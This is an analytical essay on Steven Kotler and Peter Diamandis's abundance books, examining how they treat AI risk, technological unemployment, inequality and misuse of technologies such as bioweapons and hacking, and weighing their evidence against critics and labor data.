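# AI risk, job loss and downside scenarios in the abundance books of Steven Kotler and Peter Diamandis

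## The four books and their argument that people fear the future too much

Steven Kotler and Peter Diamandis are American authors who argue that fast-improving technologies can meet the basic needs of everyone on Earth. They call this condition abundance and make the case for it in four books: *Abundance* (2012), *Bold* (2015), *The Future Is Faster Than You Think* (2020) and *We Are as Gods* (2026). The books are mostly about benefits, such as cheap energy, clean water and better medicine. They also discuss what the same technologies may do to jobs and human survival, and offer a psychological theory of why people worry about the future more than, in the authors' view, the facts justify.

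Kotler is a journalist and the founder of the Flow Research Collective, which works on peak performance. Diamandis earned a medical degree at Harvard, became an entrepreneur and founded the XPRIZE Foundation, a non-profit that runs prize competitions for inventors. *Abundância* (Diamandis and Kotler, 2012), the Portuguese translation of *Abundance*, says that they met in 2000, when Kotler wrote a magazine article about the foundation, and that they shared the ideas and the writing equally. Diamandis also has a financial interest in the subject. *Technology Solved Scarcity*, the pair's own 2026 summary of their latest book, credits him with founding more than 25 companies in fields that include AI, health and space.

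*Abundance* argues that few resources are truly scarce and that most are only hard to reach. Its opening example is aluminum. Napoleon III's most honored dinner guests ate with it while the others ate with gold, but electrolysis made the metal cheap after 1886. Big Think's *Our Future of Abundance* (2012) quotes Diamandis and Kotler as wanting to provide everyone with "a life of possibility," which they distinguish from a life of luxury. They thought this achievable within 25 years. *Bold* is a manual for entrepreneurs who want to build large companies on the new technologies. *The Future Is Faster Than You Think* argues that separate technologies are converging and that the combination will remake most industries within about a decade. *We Are as Gods* argues that much of the promised abundance has arrived, and that human minds and institutions have not kept up with it.

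### How an exponential technology grows

In *We Are as Gods*, Diamandis and Kotler (2026) define an exponential technology as one that regularly doubles in performance while its price falls. Their standard example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a steady interval. They argue that once engineers can turn a product into digital code, the product improves along with the chips.

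In 2012 Diamandis and Kotler explained doubling with a walk. Thirty ordinary steps of one meter take a person 30 meters. If each step is instead twice as long as the one before (1 meter, 2, 4, 8 and so on), thirty steps cover about 1.07 million kilometers, or nearly 27 times around the Earth. Yet after fifteen steps the walker has gone only 33 kilometers. They think this slow start is why people initially underrate technologies that improve by doubling.

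The result depends heavily on the doubling interval. Diamandis and Kotler give it as eighteen months on one page of *We Are as Gods* and describe Moore's law as a yearly doubling on the next. Over fifteen years, a yearly doubling multiplies performance by 32,768. At eighteen months the factor is 1,024, and at two years, another common version, it is about 181. Growth can also slow. In *Abundance* they noted that solar power supplied about 1 percent of energy and was growing by 30 percent a year, a rate that, if sustained, put it 18 years from supplying all energy. Solar power has grown very fast since 2012, but with four of those years left it is still far from doing so.

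### Where the books put their warnings

The main discussion of danger in *Abundance* is an appendix. The contents of the 2014 edition list "Dangers of the Exponentials" at pages 321 to 332, after nineteen chapters, an afterword and 78 pages of charts and data (Diamandis and Kotler, 2014). The first edition had the same order. The eighteenth chapter, "Risk and Failure," is about the risks innovators take with their own projects. *Bold* has no chapter on dangers. *The Future Is Faster Than You Think* covers them late, in a chapter called "Threats and Solutions" in the last of its three parts. Katie Hafner, a journalist who covers health care, wrote in Undark's *A Starry-Eyed Vision of the Future* that the book begins to feel plausible in this last part, before it moves on to virtual worlds and space colonies.

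*We Are as Gods* has a full chapter called "The Dark Side of Abundance" (pages 101 to 128). It takes up about a seventh of the main text and comes in the middle of the book, before three chapters of advice. The appendixes give less space to harms than to abundance, with 10 pages on harms, 30 pages of charts offered as proof of abundance and 18 pages on the technologies behind it.

Page counts show what Kotler and Diamandis wanted readers to see first and how much room they gave it. Between 2012 and 2026, they moved the dangers out of the back matter and into the argument. The counts don't measure how well the twelve pages or the twenty-eight are argued. They also leave out warnings elsewhere, such as the one on the opening pages of *Abundance* to expect economic crises, natural disasters and terrorist attacks along the way.

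### Why, in the authors' view, people expect the worst

One argument recurs in the series, and it has three steps:

1. Evolution favored brains that raised too many alarms over brains that missed a real threat.
2. News companies live on attention, and bad news gets more of it, so they supply bad news.
3. People who follow the news therefore think that the world is in worse shape, and the future darker, than the evidence warrants.

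The 2012 version of the argument explains excessive fear of the future through the amygdala, a small region in the brain's temporal lobe. Diamandis and Kotler describe it as the first filter for incoming information and as an alarm that is hard to switch off. In their account, it evolved for immediate threats, such as a tiger in the bushes. Many modern dangers, such as a market crash or a terrorist attack, are matters of probability and never go away completely, so the alarm stays on. The media also compete to trigger it. As evidence, Diamandis and Kotler invite readers to sort the stories in the *Washington Post* into positive and negative, and report that more than 90 percent were negative when they tried it. They give no method for this informal count. They also simplify the anatomy, since the amygdala responds to rewards as well, but the argument could hold without the anatomical claim.

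Diamandis and Kotler also draw on the work of Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist who won a Nobel Prize in economics for research on judgment under uncertainty. Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed that people rely on mental shortcuts that usually work but sometimes produce systematic errors. Diamandis and Kotler focus on the errors that work against optimism. Negativity bias leads people to give bad news more weight than good, and confirmation bias leads them to remember what fits their existing view. Anchoring ties their thinking to a single piece of information. Kahneman's example is Londoners of the late nineteenth century, who saw the streets filling with horse manure and could not imagine the car. Diamandis and Kotler also argue that a frightened brain has less room for compassion, and that constant alarm therefore weakens the wish to fix the problems that cause it.

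In the 2026 version, Diamandis and Kotler base their explanation on prediction instead of the amygdala. They describe the brain as an engine that compares the present with the past to save energy. In their account, the body releases stress hormones when a prediction fails. They argue that technology changes the world so fast that the past offers few good comparisons, so people fall back first on myths and then on visions of the apocalypse. As evidence, they count superhero films and television shows, which rose from a handful in the decade after 1968 to about ninety between 2000 and 2010. They do not compare this count with the total number of productions or consider that digital effects made such films easier to shoot.

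The first chapter of *We Are as Gods* also contains the passage most relevant to AI. The authors note that 78 percent of companies use AI and complain that headlines dwell instead on the threat to the economy, to political stability and to "our very survival." They then list "similar fears" that video games will rot minds, text messages will ruin language and robots will take jobs. The authors call these fears similar but give no reason here to think that a warning about survival is as weak as one about text messages. The number of companies that use a technology also has no bearing on whether it could get out of control. A few pages earlier, the authors list autonomous weapons and cyber warfare among modern miracles.

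Kotler and Diamandis do not keep this tone throughout. In the same chapter they call "holy terror" an essential tool for what lies ahead, and Kotler's page for *We Are as Gods* includes the line "Intelligence without wisdom leads to extinction." Chapter six gives readers reasons for some of the fear of AI that they learned to distrust in chapter one.

### The Upworthy study

For the second step of the argument, that bad news sells, Kotler and Diamandis cite a 2023 paper on Upworthy, a website that became known for clickable, mostly uplifting stories. By their account, the click-through rate rose two to three percent for every negative word in a headline.

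*Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analyzes headline experiments from Upworthy, whose editors used to write several headlines for one story, show them to visitors at random and keep the winner. The data cover 12,448 experiments, with 53,699 headlines and more than 205 million views. Because each experiment held the story constant, the researchers could isolate the effect of the wording. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, one more negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3 percent, and one more positive word lowered it by about 1 percent.

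Kotler and Diamandis quote the 2.3 percent figure correctly, but it is easy to misread because it is a relative increase on a small base. The average headline drew clicks from 1.39 percent of the people who saw it, or 139 in every 10,000. One more negative word raised that to about 142. Other features of a headline could matter far more. In one experiment, two headlines for the same story drew clicks from 0.92 and 0.21 percent of viewers. A publisher with hundreds of millions of views still has reason to care about three extra clicks in 10,000, and Robertson and colleagues regard effects of this size as meaningful in their field.

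Robertson and colleagues had predicted that words of fear and anger would attract readers. Sad words did, but fear words slightly reduced clicks and anger words had no clear effect. If an ancient danger detector drove the choice of what to read, fear words should have done best. The researchers also caution that their data describe stories, not individual readers, and do not show what anyone felt.

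Kotler and Diamandis cite a second study, from Cambridge, for the claim that social media users are twice as likely to click on negative news. They appear to mean *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* (Watson, van der Linden and colleagues, 2024), which examined 95,282 articles from four American and British news sites. The paper measured sharing rather than clicking, and found that users were 1.91 times as likely to post a link to a negative article, with a much larger effect on Facebook than on Twitter. Sharing is a poor proxy for clicking because it is public and people often do it to attack political opponents. The mistake does little to weaken the broader claim, because sharing also spreads bad news. Watson and colleagues do list earlier studies in which positive articles spread further, including one of Dutch news.

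### From biased news to false warnings

The first two steps of the argument are that people notice threats too readily and that the media feed the habit. Even if both are sound, they show very little about whether any particular warning is true, because a bias of this kind spreads true and false alarms alike. *False Optimism*, a reader's review on a personal website, calls it a non sequitur to infer from biased attention that the problems are not real. Its example is acid rain, which by its account Diamandis and Kotler treat as a needless panic. The predicted damage did not occur, in large part because governments and industries heeded the warnings and cut their emissions.

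Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 percent chance that some danger is real, and the media sound the alarm 95 percent of the time when such a danger is real and 80 percent of the time when it is not. An alarm should then raise the reader's estimate to 0.095 ÷ (0.095 + 0.72), or about 12 percent. The alarm is nearly worthless as evidence, but it gives no reason to go below 10 percent. Someone who learns that the news is biased should ignore it and judge the danger by whatever else is known, which may or may not be reassuring.

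Diamandis's example of the tiger in the bushes has a similar problem. In a Big Think interview, he described an ancestor who hears a rustle and thinks of a tiger. It is nearly always the wind, but the one time in a hundred that it is a tiger, the alarm saves a life. The ancestor's policy works, because jumping at a 1 percent chance is sensible whenever being eaten is more than a hundred times as bad as jumping for nothing. The same reasoning favors attention to unlikely disasters when the loss would be enormous and the precaution small. Fear also does harm, as Diamandis and Kotler rightly insist, and a person who jumped at everything would get nothing done. Whether an alarm deserves a response depends on its probability and its stakes, which we can't work out from brain anatomy.

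*Abundance* also reports that people overestimate their chances of avoiding bankruptcy or cancer. Diamandis and Kotler conclude that humans are optimists about themselves and pessimists about the world. In European survey data collected by Our World in Data, respondents are likewise more hopeful about their own finances than about their country's economy. This gap does not show which judgment is mistaken. National pessimism in these surveys also rises with recessions, so it responds at least partly to real events. And workers who think automation will eliminate other people's jobs may underestimate the risk to their own.

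Diamandis and Kotler seldom state the bad inference outright. In 2012 they called worries about pandemics, terrorism and a widening gap between rich and poor valid, and promised to answer them. The larger problem is that they diagnose the people who worry before presenting those people's arguments.

### The critics, and the trends that hold up

Rob Atkinson, who heads the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that is friendly to technology, debated Diamandis on public radio in 2012. He joked that Diamandis and Kotler must have an "anti-amygdala" that lets through only good news. His more serious objection was arithmetic. He put median world income at about $800 a year and productivity growth at about 3.5 percent, which gives $1,900 after 25 years. Growth of 7 percent, a rate he said the world had never reached, would give about $4,000, which would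 be a great gain for the people concerned but still far from abundance. He added that Moore's law applies to information technology, while productivity in construction had fallen for two decades.

Timothy Ogden, reviewing *Abundance* for the Stanford Social Innovation Review, called it "techno-utopianism at its worst." He objected to its praise for One Laptop per Child, a program to give cheap computers to children in poor countries, because there was no evidence that the program had helped them. He also wrote that Diamandis and Kotler acknowledge that a village water system needs community support and paid maintenance, but then proceed as though only a technical breakthrough were missing.

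Hafner found the same habit in the health chapter of the 2020 book. The authors imply that a single drug explains why the number of Americans living with pulmonary hypertension, a rare lung disorder, rose from 2,000 to 40,000. Specialists told her that better awareness and earlier diagnosis also contributed. The authors report that full-body screening by a company Diamandis co-founded found serious problems in 14.4 percent of clients. They don't mention false positives, unnecessary treatment or the lack of evidence that such screening improves outcomes. Of the three reviews, Undark's comes closest to saying that the authors leave out harms. Ogden and Atkinson mainly dispute the size of the benefits, and none of the three reviewers discusses the danger of AI escaping human control.

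Some of the newer figures also deserve scrutiny. Kotler and Diamandis state in the same summary that more than seven billion people owned a smartphone in 2025 and that about 5.5 billion were online. The first number probably counts subscriptions, and many people have more than one. They also calculate that a modern phone's functions would once have cost about $7.1 million, and conclude that nearly seven billion people have become multimillionaires, although phone owners cannot spend that sum.

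Kotler and Diamandis's best reply is that the central trends are real. They report that more than 200 million people left extreme poverty over twenty years, more than a billion gained electricity and over two billion gained safe drinking water. International agencies report gains on this scale, and none of the three critics denies that life has improved for most people. Kotler and Diamandis also wrote in 2012 that infant mortality fell by 90 percent over the twentieth century, despite an influenza pandemic and a world war that together killed about 110 million people. These numbers are evidence against the belief that everything is getting worse, but they are weaker evidence about a technology with no long record, and they cannot reflect a catastrophe that has not yet happened. Averages also don't show who is harmed by progress. Kotler and Diamandis are less dismissive of that harm than their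 first chapter suggests. In their summary of the 2026 book, they mention "real fears about an abundance of technological unemployment."

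## Job loss, inequality and the purpose of work

Kotler and Diamandis mention "real fears" of technological unemployment in 2026, and these fears go back to their first book. The term means that machines take over work faster than new work appears for people. They have never denied that this could happen, but how much it worries them and what they propose to do about it have changed several times.

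### From "no guarantee" to "the wrong question"

The appendix to *Abundance* briefly discusses robots and jobs. A review on the blog Portrait of the Dumbass, written four years after the book came out, reproduces the main passages. One suggests that exponential technologies may eventually let people live well without jobs and spend their time on leisure, art or restoring the environment. This passage is in quotation marks, so Diamandis and Kotler are probably quoting an expert they agree with. They also use a line that the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff published in 2011, that the world has enough stuff but too few ways for people to "work and prove that they deserve" it. They hope a new kind of economics will help, but concede there is "no guarantee" it will bring more jobs or another way of sharing resources. The blogger, who wanted the book's future to come true, complained that the book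 gave the economic side very little attention.

*Bold* presents the same process as an opportunity. One of its main examples is Kodak, which once employed about 140,000 people and filed for bankruptcy in 2012. That year, Facebook bought Instagram, a photo company with 13 employees, for $1 billion. The book is meant for entrepreneurs, and the lesson for them is to build the next Instagram. But a successor that small could have hired very few of Kodak's workers.

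In posts between 2014 and 2017, Diamandis named unemployment, rather than killer robots, as his main worry about AI. In 2016 he discussed universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone, as a possible response. Vivek Wadhwa, a technology writer who taught at Singularity University, which Diamandis co-founded, was gloomier. The headline of his 2014 *Washington Post* column forecast a jobless future "no matter what the government does." Diamandis also presented job loss as freeing. In a talk reported by the University at Buffalo (2018), he said that many people hold jobs they never dreamed of, such as cashier, and that he saw a world in which they could devote their time to their passions.

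*The Future Is Faster Than You Think* takes a calmer view of work. It argues that automation replaces old jobs with new ones rather than wiping jobs out, and supports this with a story about bank tellers, a ratio from McKinsey and a forecast from Goldman Sachs.

By 2026, Kotler and Diamandis had changed the question they asked about work. In their summary of *We Are as Gods*, they write that asking what happens when machines take our jobs is "the wrong question," and that the right one is what happens when intelligence becomes abundant. In their account, machines take over tasks, then workflows, then entire categories of effort, but only "low-leverage work" disappears. They say creativity, judgment, taste and ethics remain, which they group under the word discernment.

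For people who are paid for their expert reasoning, the two questions are hard to separate. If that reasoning becomes cheap, they will earn less unless buyers want much more of it. The authors also write that one person will be able to do what once took a team. The rest of the team will then need something else to do, and the term "low-leverage" doesn't help them plan, because the authors give no way to identify such work before a machine can do it.

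### Cash machines and bank tellers

Banks installed cash machines all over the United States, yet for decades the number of human tellers did not fall. The economist James Bessen, who gathered the data, used it in *Toil and Technology* (2015) to argue that technology was moving workers into new jobs and not replacing them entirely. According to his explanation, quoted in Finch Capital's *Innovative technology is displacing workers to new jobs rather than replacing them*, cash machines cut the number of tellers that an average urban branch needed from 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004. This made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and the number of urban branches rose by 43 percent.

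The growth in branches does not quite offset the smaller staff at each one. If 1.43 times as many branches each had 65 percent of the original staff, the total number of tellers would fall by about 7 percent. Nationally, however, the number held steady and even rose slightly, according to Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015), so cheaper branches cannot be the whole explanation. American lawmakers were also lifting old limits on where banks could open branches, which would have raised the number of branches even without ATMs. In Northern Europe, by contrast, branches and retail banking staff fell by 30 to 50 percent, according to the investment firm Finch Capital.

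The Richmond Fed (2025) reports that US bank branches peaked at more than 90,000 in 2010 and have since fallen by roughly 20,000. The number of tellers has also fallen. CUInsight, a site for credit unions, gives the official 2014 count as 520,500, with about 480,000 expected in 2024. *Tellers*, an occupational guide from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, puts the number at 339,200 in 2025, 35 percent below the 2014 count. The agency expects it to fall another 13 percent by 2035. It attributes the decline to online banking and mobile check deposits, which spare customers the trip to a branch.

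Cash machines had made branches cheaper to run, so banks wanted more of them, but smartphones then made many branches unnecessary. The smartphone, one of Diamandis and Kotler's favorite examples of abundance, helped end the employment record that they cite as reassurance.

Diamandis and Kotler could have anticipated the fall in teller jobs. Ten months before their 2020 book came out, Bankrate (2019) reported that the government had forecast a drop of about 8 percent by 2026, and that the number of jobs had fallen by slightly more than that within a year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics was by then projecting a further 12 percent decline from 2018 to 2028. Others were also optimistic about tellers at the time. Brookings' *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker* counted 472,000 tellers in 2018 and stressed that this was over 10 percent more than in 2000.

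New jobs have replaced some of the lost teller positions. Kiernan's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* describes relationship bankers and universal bankers, who sell products and advise customers. These jobs paid nearly $70,000 a year when they appeared in the early 2010s and now pay around $52,000. Only 4 percent of tellers move up into better-paid occupations such as loan officer, and 83 percent have no bachelor's degree, which most of those occupations require. Still, teller employment was stable for decades, and many tellers could work a full career alongside the machines. The case supports the claim that automation can leave employment intact for a long time, but not that it will keep doing so.

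### The McKinsey and Goldman Sachs figures

The ratio of 2.6 jobs created by the internet for every job lost comes from *Internet Matters*, published in 2011 by the McKinsey Global Institute, the consulting firm's research arm. McKinsey asked more than 4,800 small and medium-sized companies in several countries how the internet had affected their staffing. The survey missed companies that the internet had put out of business, such as travel agencies and record shops. McKinsey's separate estimate for the French economy partly fills this gap. It estimated that over fifteen years the internet destroyed 500,000 jobs in France and created 1.2 million, a ratio of 2.4, so the finding is not just an artifact of the survey. But both ratios describe a network that people used to reach customers and colleagues, and the ratio may be different for an AI system that can do the colleagues' work.

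Goldman Sachs estimated in 2017 that self-driving vehicles could eliminate 300,000 American driving jobs a year at the peak of the transition. Diamandis and Kotler are reassured that society would have 25 years to adapt. Goldman counted about 4 million driving jobs in 2014. If a driver's career lasts 40 years, about 100,000 drivers retire each year, so retirement would absorb a third of the losses at the peak. The other drivers would need new work. In late 2026 people still drive most American trucks, so the forecast rate and timetable remain largely untested.

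The reassurance depends entirely on the 25-year timescale, which is a guess about how fast the change will happen. Diamandis has told Robb Report Singapore that technological acceleration has no "velocity knob." *The Future Is Faster Than You Think* also relies on a slow transition, which is odd given its title.

### Young workers and the Remote Labor Index

So far, national figures give little support to the idea of mass unemployment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Industry and occupational employment projections overview and highlights, 2024–34* (2026) projects that American employment will grow 3.1 percent over the decade, from 170.0 million to 175.2 million. Health care and professional services account for most of the gain, and retail for most of the losses. This is a forecast, and the agency's forecast for tellers was far too high.

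The warning signs of job loss are among young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) examined records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. It found that since late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed work. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. Yale's Budget Lab found in October 2025 that the overall mix of American occupations was not changing much faster than in earlier waves of technology. The findings are compatible because young workers in a few occupations are too small a group to move the national figures. Higher interest rates and a correction after the hiring boom of 2021 may also explain part of the decline among young workers. Both studies predate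 the much stronger AI systems of 2026.

If the pattern lasts, it is a problem for the advice to rely on discernment, because people usually learn judgment by doing simpler work under someone who already has it. Kiernan makes a similar point about banks, where the teller's job used to be a way into finance for people without a degree.

The Remote Labor Index measures more directly what AI can do, by testing AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid people to complete. Human evaluators judge whether an agent's result is at least as good as the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* and found that the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, that its Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 percent. Two other leading models in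 the same comparison scored about 21 percent.

The index doesn't count lost jobs. It leaves out work that needs a physical presence, and freelancers also have to find clients and work out what they want. But the projects include creative work such as animation, architecture and product design, and the authors list creativity among the things machines don't supply. The rise took thirteen months, so someone who chose a career in 2025 based on that list would have had very little time to reconsider.

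### When prices fall faster than wages, and when they don't

Kotler and Diamandis's main answer to lost income is demonetization, their term for technology driving the price of a good or service toward zero. Diamandis applied the idea to household budgets in 2016, arguing that the cost of living would plummet over the next twenty years. People could then live well on less money.

The argument is sound but limited. Real income is income divided by prices, so prices must fall by the same proportion as income for a person to break even. If someone's pay falls from $50,000 to $25,000 while the cost of living falls by 40 percent, the $25,000 buys what about $41,700 ($25,000 ÷ 0.6) bought before. That person is about 17 percent poorer, rather than 50 percent. Lower prices help someone with no income only if somebody transfers money or goods to them. Lower prices do make that transfer cheaper, which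 supports the argument.

A fall of 40 percent is also harder to achieve than it sounds. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, American single parents spent more than half of their budgets on food and housing in 2016. If food and housing prices stayed the same, everything else would have to become at least 80 percent cheaper to bring the total down by 40 percent. Software can make music and maps nearly free, but it has much less effect on the price of land. A reader of Econlib (2012), an economics site that had quoted *Abundance* on the subject, remarked that people would be well off if they could dematerialize transportation, housing, food and health care. Diamandis and Kotler expect technology to make these goods cheaper too, for example through autonomous cars and vertical farms, but until it does, the poorest households benefit least from demonetization.

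### Smartphone millionaires and technophilanthropists

The claim that a $7.1 million smartphone makes its owner a multimillionaire applies demonetization to inequality. The valuation has grown since 2012, when Kotler and Diamandis listed the camera, stereo, encyclopedia and other goods that a well-off American had owned twenty years earlier and put the total at more than $10,000. In 2026 they wrote that a smartphone from 2010 held over a million dollars' worth of 1980s technology.

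The lower figure is based on what people actually bought. The higher ones are based on what each function would have cost in an earlier decade, whether or not anyone would have paid that much. A farmer who uses free video calls gains at most what the calls are worth to the farmer, not the price of a 1980s videoconferencing system that the farmer would never have bought.

The method gives a stranger result when it is used to measure inequality. If one person owns $1,000 and another owns $1 billion, the richer person has a million times as much. If each then gets a phone counted as $7.1 million, the richer person appears to own only about 142 times as much, although neither can buy anything that was out of reach before. Equal access to knowledge is a real form of equality, and the authors are right that income statistics leave it out, but such access gives nobody a claim on land, company shares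 or political influence.

Rick Searle raised the question of power in 2012 in *Reflections on Abundance*, published on Utopia or Dystopia. He hopes the book's predictions come true but writes that it barely mentions inequality. He also accuses it of ignoring technological unemployment, which is slightly unfair, since the appendix discusses it. His best argument is that the effects of a new technology depend on where it arrives. A mobile phone replaces nothing in a village without telephones, and a medical app is a pure gain where there are no nurses. In the United States, the same app competes with people who trained as nurses because they had been told the country needed more. The world's poor can therefore benefit while many workers in rich countries lose. The gains in electricity and clean water that Diamandis and Kotler report are consistent with this argument, so they do not refute it.

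Searle also criticizes technophilanthropists, Diamandis and Kotler's term for people who became rich through technology and spend the money on global problems. *Abundance* compares them to Andrew Carnegie and John D. Rockefeller and praises the Giving Pledge, in which billionaires promise to donate at least half of their wealth. Searle admires the Gates Foundation but points out that Carnegie earned ten thousand times as much as his lowest-paid workers. He also cites an estimate that the world's thousand or so billionaires owned almost twice as much as the poorest 2.5 billion people. By that estimate, if all the billionaires gave half their wealth to the poorest, they would roughly double what the poorest owned. That would do enormous good, but the donors would decide whether and how to give, and it could happen only once, whereas a wage, or a basic income that a government is obliged to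 pay, arrives every month.

Diamandis and Kotler have since conceded part of this, and their 2026 book discusses job disruption in its chapter on the dark side of abundance. Danaylov (2026), in *Steven Kotler on We Are As Gods*, describes pressing Kotler on whether technophilanthropists are visionaries or new robber barons, and reports that the two agreed about the gap between humanity's power and its wisdom. The pair's work is still weak on ownership. The Kirkus review of their latest book notes that the question of who will control these technologies is "conspicuously absent."

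### The Paradise Paradox and Universe 25

In 2018 Diamandis spoke of people freed from dull jobs to follow their passions. "The Paradise Paradox," a chapter in Diamandis and Kotler's *We Are as Gods*, considers the possibility that they would not, because people who have everything they need may lose the challenges that gave their lives purpose. The publisher's description of the book includes the line "Abundance without meaning leads to collapse." This is a change for the series, which had mostly treated unmet needs as the problem.

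Their most prominent evidence is an experiment with mice. John Calhoun, a researcher at the US National Institute of Mental Health, built a pen about 2.6 meters square that he called Universe 25. It had no predators, unlimited food and water, and nesting space for 3,840 mice. In July 1968 he put in four pairs. After the first births, the population doubled about every 55 days until it reached 620, then grew more slowly and peaked at 2,200 on day 560. By then many females were neglecting or attacking their young, and some males, whom Calhoun called "the beautiful ones," did nothing but eat, sleep and groom themselves. No mouse born after about day 600 survived. In 1972, with 122 old animals left, Calhoun expected the colony to die out, and he saw no logical reason why the same could not happen to humans.

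Danaylov sums up the lesson as collapse from "the absence of challenge and meaning." Calhoun, however, thought that too many mice were competing for too few social roles in a pen that none of them could leave. In the wild, surplus young animals move away. The timing also counts against blaming abundance. Food was just as plentiful in the first 300 days, when the colony flourished, as in the last 300, when it failed, but the number of mice had changed. To separate the effects of abundance and crowding, Calhoun would have needed a second pen, equally well supplied, in which he kept the population small. The experiment also didn't measure purpose.

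The effects of crowding in mice do not carry over neatly to people either. In the 1970s the psychologist Jonathan Freedman put students in crowded rooms and found little harm to their mood or performance. People can also make rules, take turns and build more space. Universe 25 works as a parable but is poor evidence for a forecast. Kotler also opens with it in *A World Without Scarcity*, a podcast interview about what abundance does to people.

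The worry doesn't depend on the mice, because a job provides colleagues, a daily structure and a recognized place in society, and money replaces none of these. In Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Essays*, a collection of expert views on AI, several contributors expect people to need new spiritual, creative and communal purposes if machines outwork them, and some also call for a basic income or a tax on machines. Diamandis and Kotler's advice to cultivate flow, creativity and purpose addresses the need for new purposes, but not the need for income. It is most useful to people whose income continues after their job ends, and in 2012 Diamandis and Kotler could not promise that it would.

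## Misuse of powerful technologies: weapons, hacking and surveillance

The appendix to *Abundance* that discusses robots and jobs begins with the possibility that new technologies will help people kill on a large scale. Diamandis and Kotler start from *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay published in *Wired* in April 2000 by Bill Joy, who was a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building things atom by atom) could make humans an endangered species.

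### Bill Joy's case for giving up some research

Joy's argument rests on self-replication and access. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, a microbe or tiny machine that copies itself can spread beyond anyone's control. Copies multiply by the same doubling that carries Diamandis and Kotler's walker around the Earth, and thirty doublings turn one copy into more than a billion. Nuclear weapons required rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons programs tended to be large. Joy expected the new technologies to need neither rare materials nor large facilities, so individuals or small groups could carry out what he called "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" without the resources of a state.

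Joy rejected technological defenses. Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularized nanotechnology, had proposed a kind of artificial immune system for the planet that would destroy dangerous replicators. Joy objected that such a system could malfunction and attack living things. He also doubted that any shield would be ready in time, and thought the side effects of developing one would be at least as dangerous as the threat itself.

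Joy thought the only option left was relinquishment, by which he meant restricting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge to limit the development of technologies that are too dangerous. His precedent was the American decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do the same. Treaties on biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993 followed. He admitted that commercial laboratories would be harder to inspect than military ones, and that companies and researchers would resist the loss of privacy.

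The precedent is weaker than Joy made it sound, because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons program. He also thought nanotechnology was quite likely to produce "assemblers," machines that could build almost anything from molecules, within twenty years, but as of 2026 nobody has one.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had first alarmed Joy, replied within months in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000). He argued that these developments were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. He later founded Singularity University with Diamandis, and the appendix takes a similar position.

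### What the 2012 appendix fears

Diamandis and Kotler agree with Joy about the dangers but reject his remedy. They warn that their own discussion is wholly inadequate to the importance of the subject. This is true of their treatment of nanotechnology. They write that the 2008 remake of *The Day the Earth Stood Still* gives a fairly faithful version of Drexler's disaster scenario, in which self-copying machines escape and consume everything in their path. They don't estimate how likely this is or explain how anyone might prevent it.

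Kotler and Diamandis give much more space to biological attacks. Andrew Hessel, who taught biotechnology at Singularity University, told them that such attacks were inevitable as the tools became cheaper and easier to use. They also report that the British astronomer Martin Rees bet $1,000 that a biological accident or act of terrorism would kill a million people by 2020. COVID-19 killed more than a million people in 2020, but scientists still dispute whether the virus came from a laboratory, so nobody knows for certain whether Rees was right.

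Their expert on hacking is Marc Goodman, who had worked for the Los Angeles police and Interpol. He worried about attacks on banks, hospitals and power grids, and about the 60,000 implanted medical devices already connected to the internet. He also expected criminals and oppressive governments to exploit people's trust in screens, because what appears on a screen is easy to fake. This was one of the better predictions in the book, as deepfakes have since shown.

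### Why Diamandis and Kotler reject restrictions

Diamandis and Kotler argue that strict regulation of biotechnology would backfire by creating a black market, driving researchers abroad and hurting small companies. They compare it mainly to Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol that began in 1920. By their figures, the prison population rose by 366 percent and drunk driving by 88 percent.

Prohibition is a poor guide, however, because millions of Americans wanted alcohol and it is easy to make. Very few people want a dangerous pathogen, so a black market would have few customers, and a modest obstacle might stop someone with little skill. Regulation can also stop short of a ban. For example, suppliers of synthetic DNA can check orders and customers while legitimate research continues.

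The appendix is much more favorable to regulating software than biology. Goodman calls it crazy to let companies release programs full of security holes and wants them held liable. He also proposes an international police force for the internet. Diamandis and Kotler describe a 2011 Senate bill that would have fined companies up to $20 million for poor security. The bill did not become law. Diamandis and Kotler never explain why rules would strangle innovation in biology but improve it in software.

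They argue more broadly that nobody can stop technology. When President George W. Bush restricted research on embryonic stem cells, they write, the work moved to countries such as Sweden, Israel and South Korea. They call this a ban, although Bush limited federal funding and left privately funded research legal. The example shows that one country acting alone can lose researchers to others. It is little guide to how an agreement among many countries would work, and in the appendix they don't mention the weapons treaties that Joy offered as his model.

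Diamandis and Kotler also say that taking Joy's advice would lead to a future of Luddites, people who reject machinery, and they compare that future to life among the Amish. Joy had written that he was not a Luddite, and he wanted to give up certain lines of research, not modern technology. *The Invisible Future*, a reply to Joy, notes that early doubters of nuclear technology included Albert Einstein and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who were "hardly Luddites."

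### Better technology as the defense

The appendix proposes faster detection and cures rather than restrictions. Diamandis and Kotler reason that warnings on Twitter travel faster than a virus, which moves only as fast as its human hosts. They describe a sensor from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that could detect airborne anthrax, plague or smallpox in under three minutes, and a $32 million laboratory in Los Angeles for testing dangerous agents quickly. Hessel imagines regional factories that would send out vaccines much as an antivirus company sends out updates.

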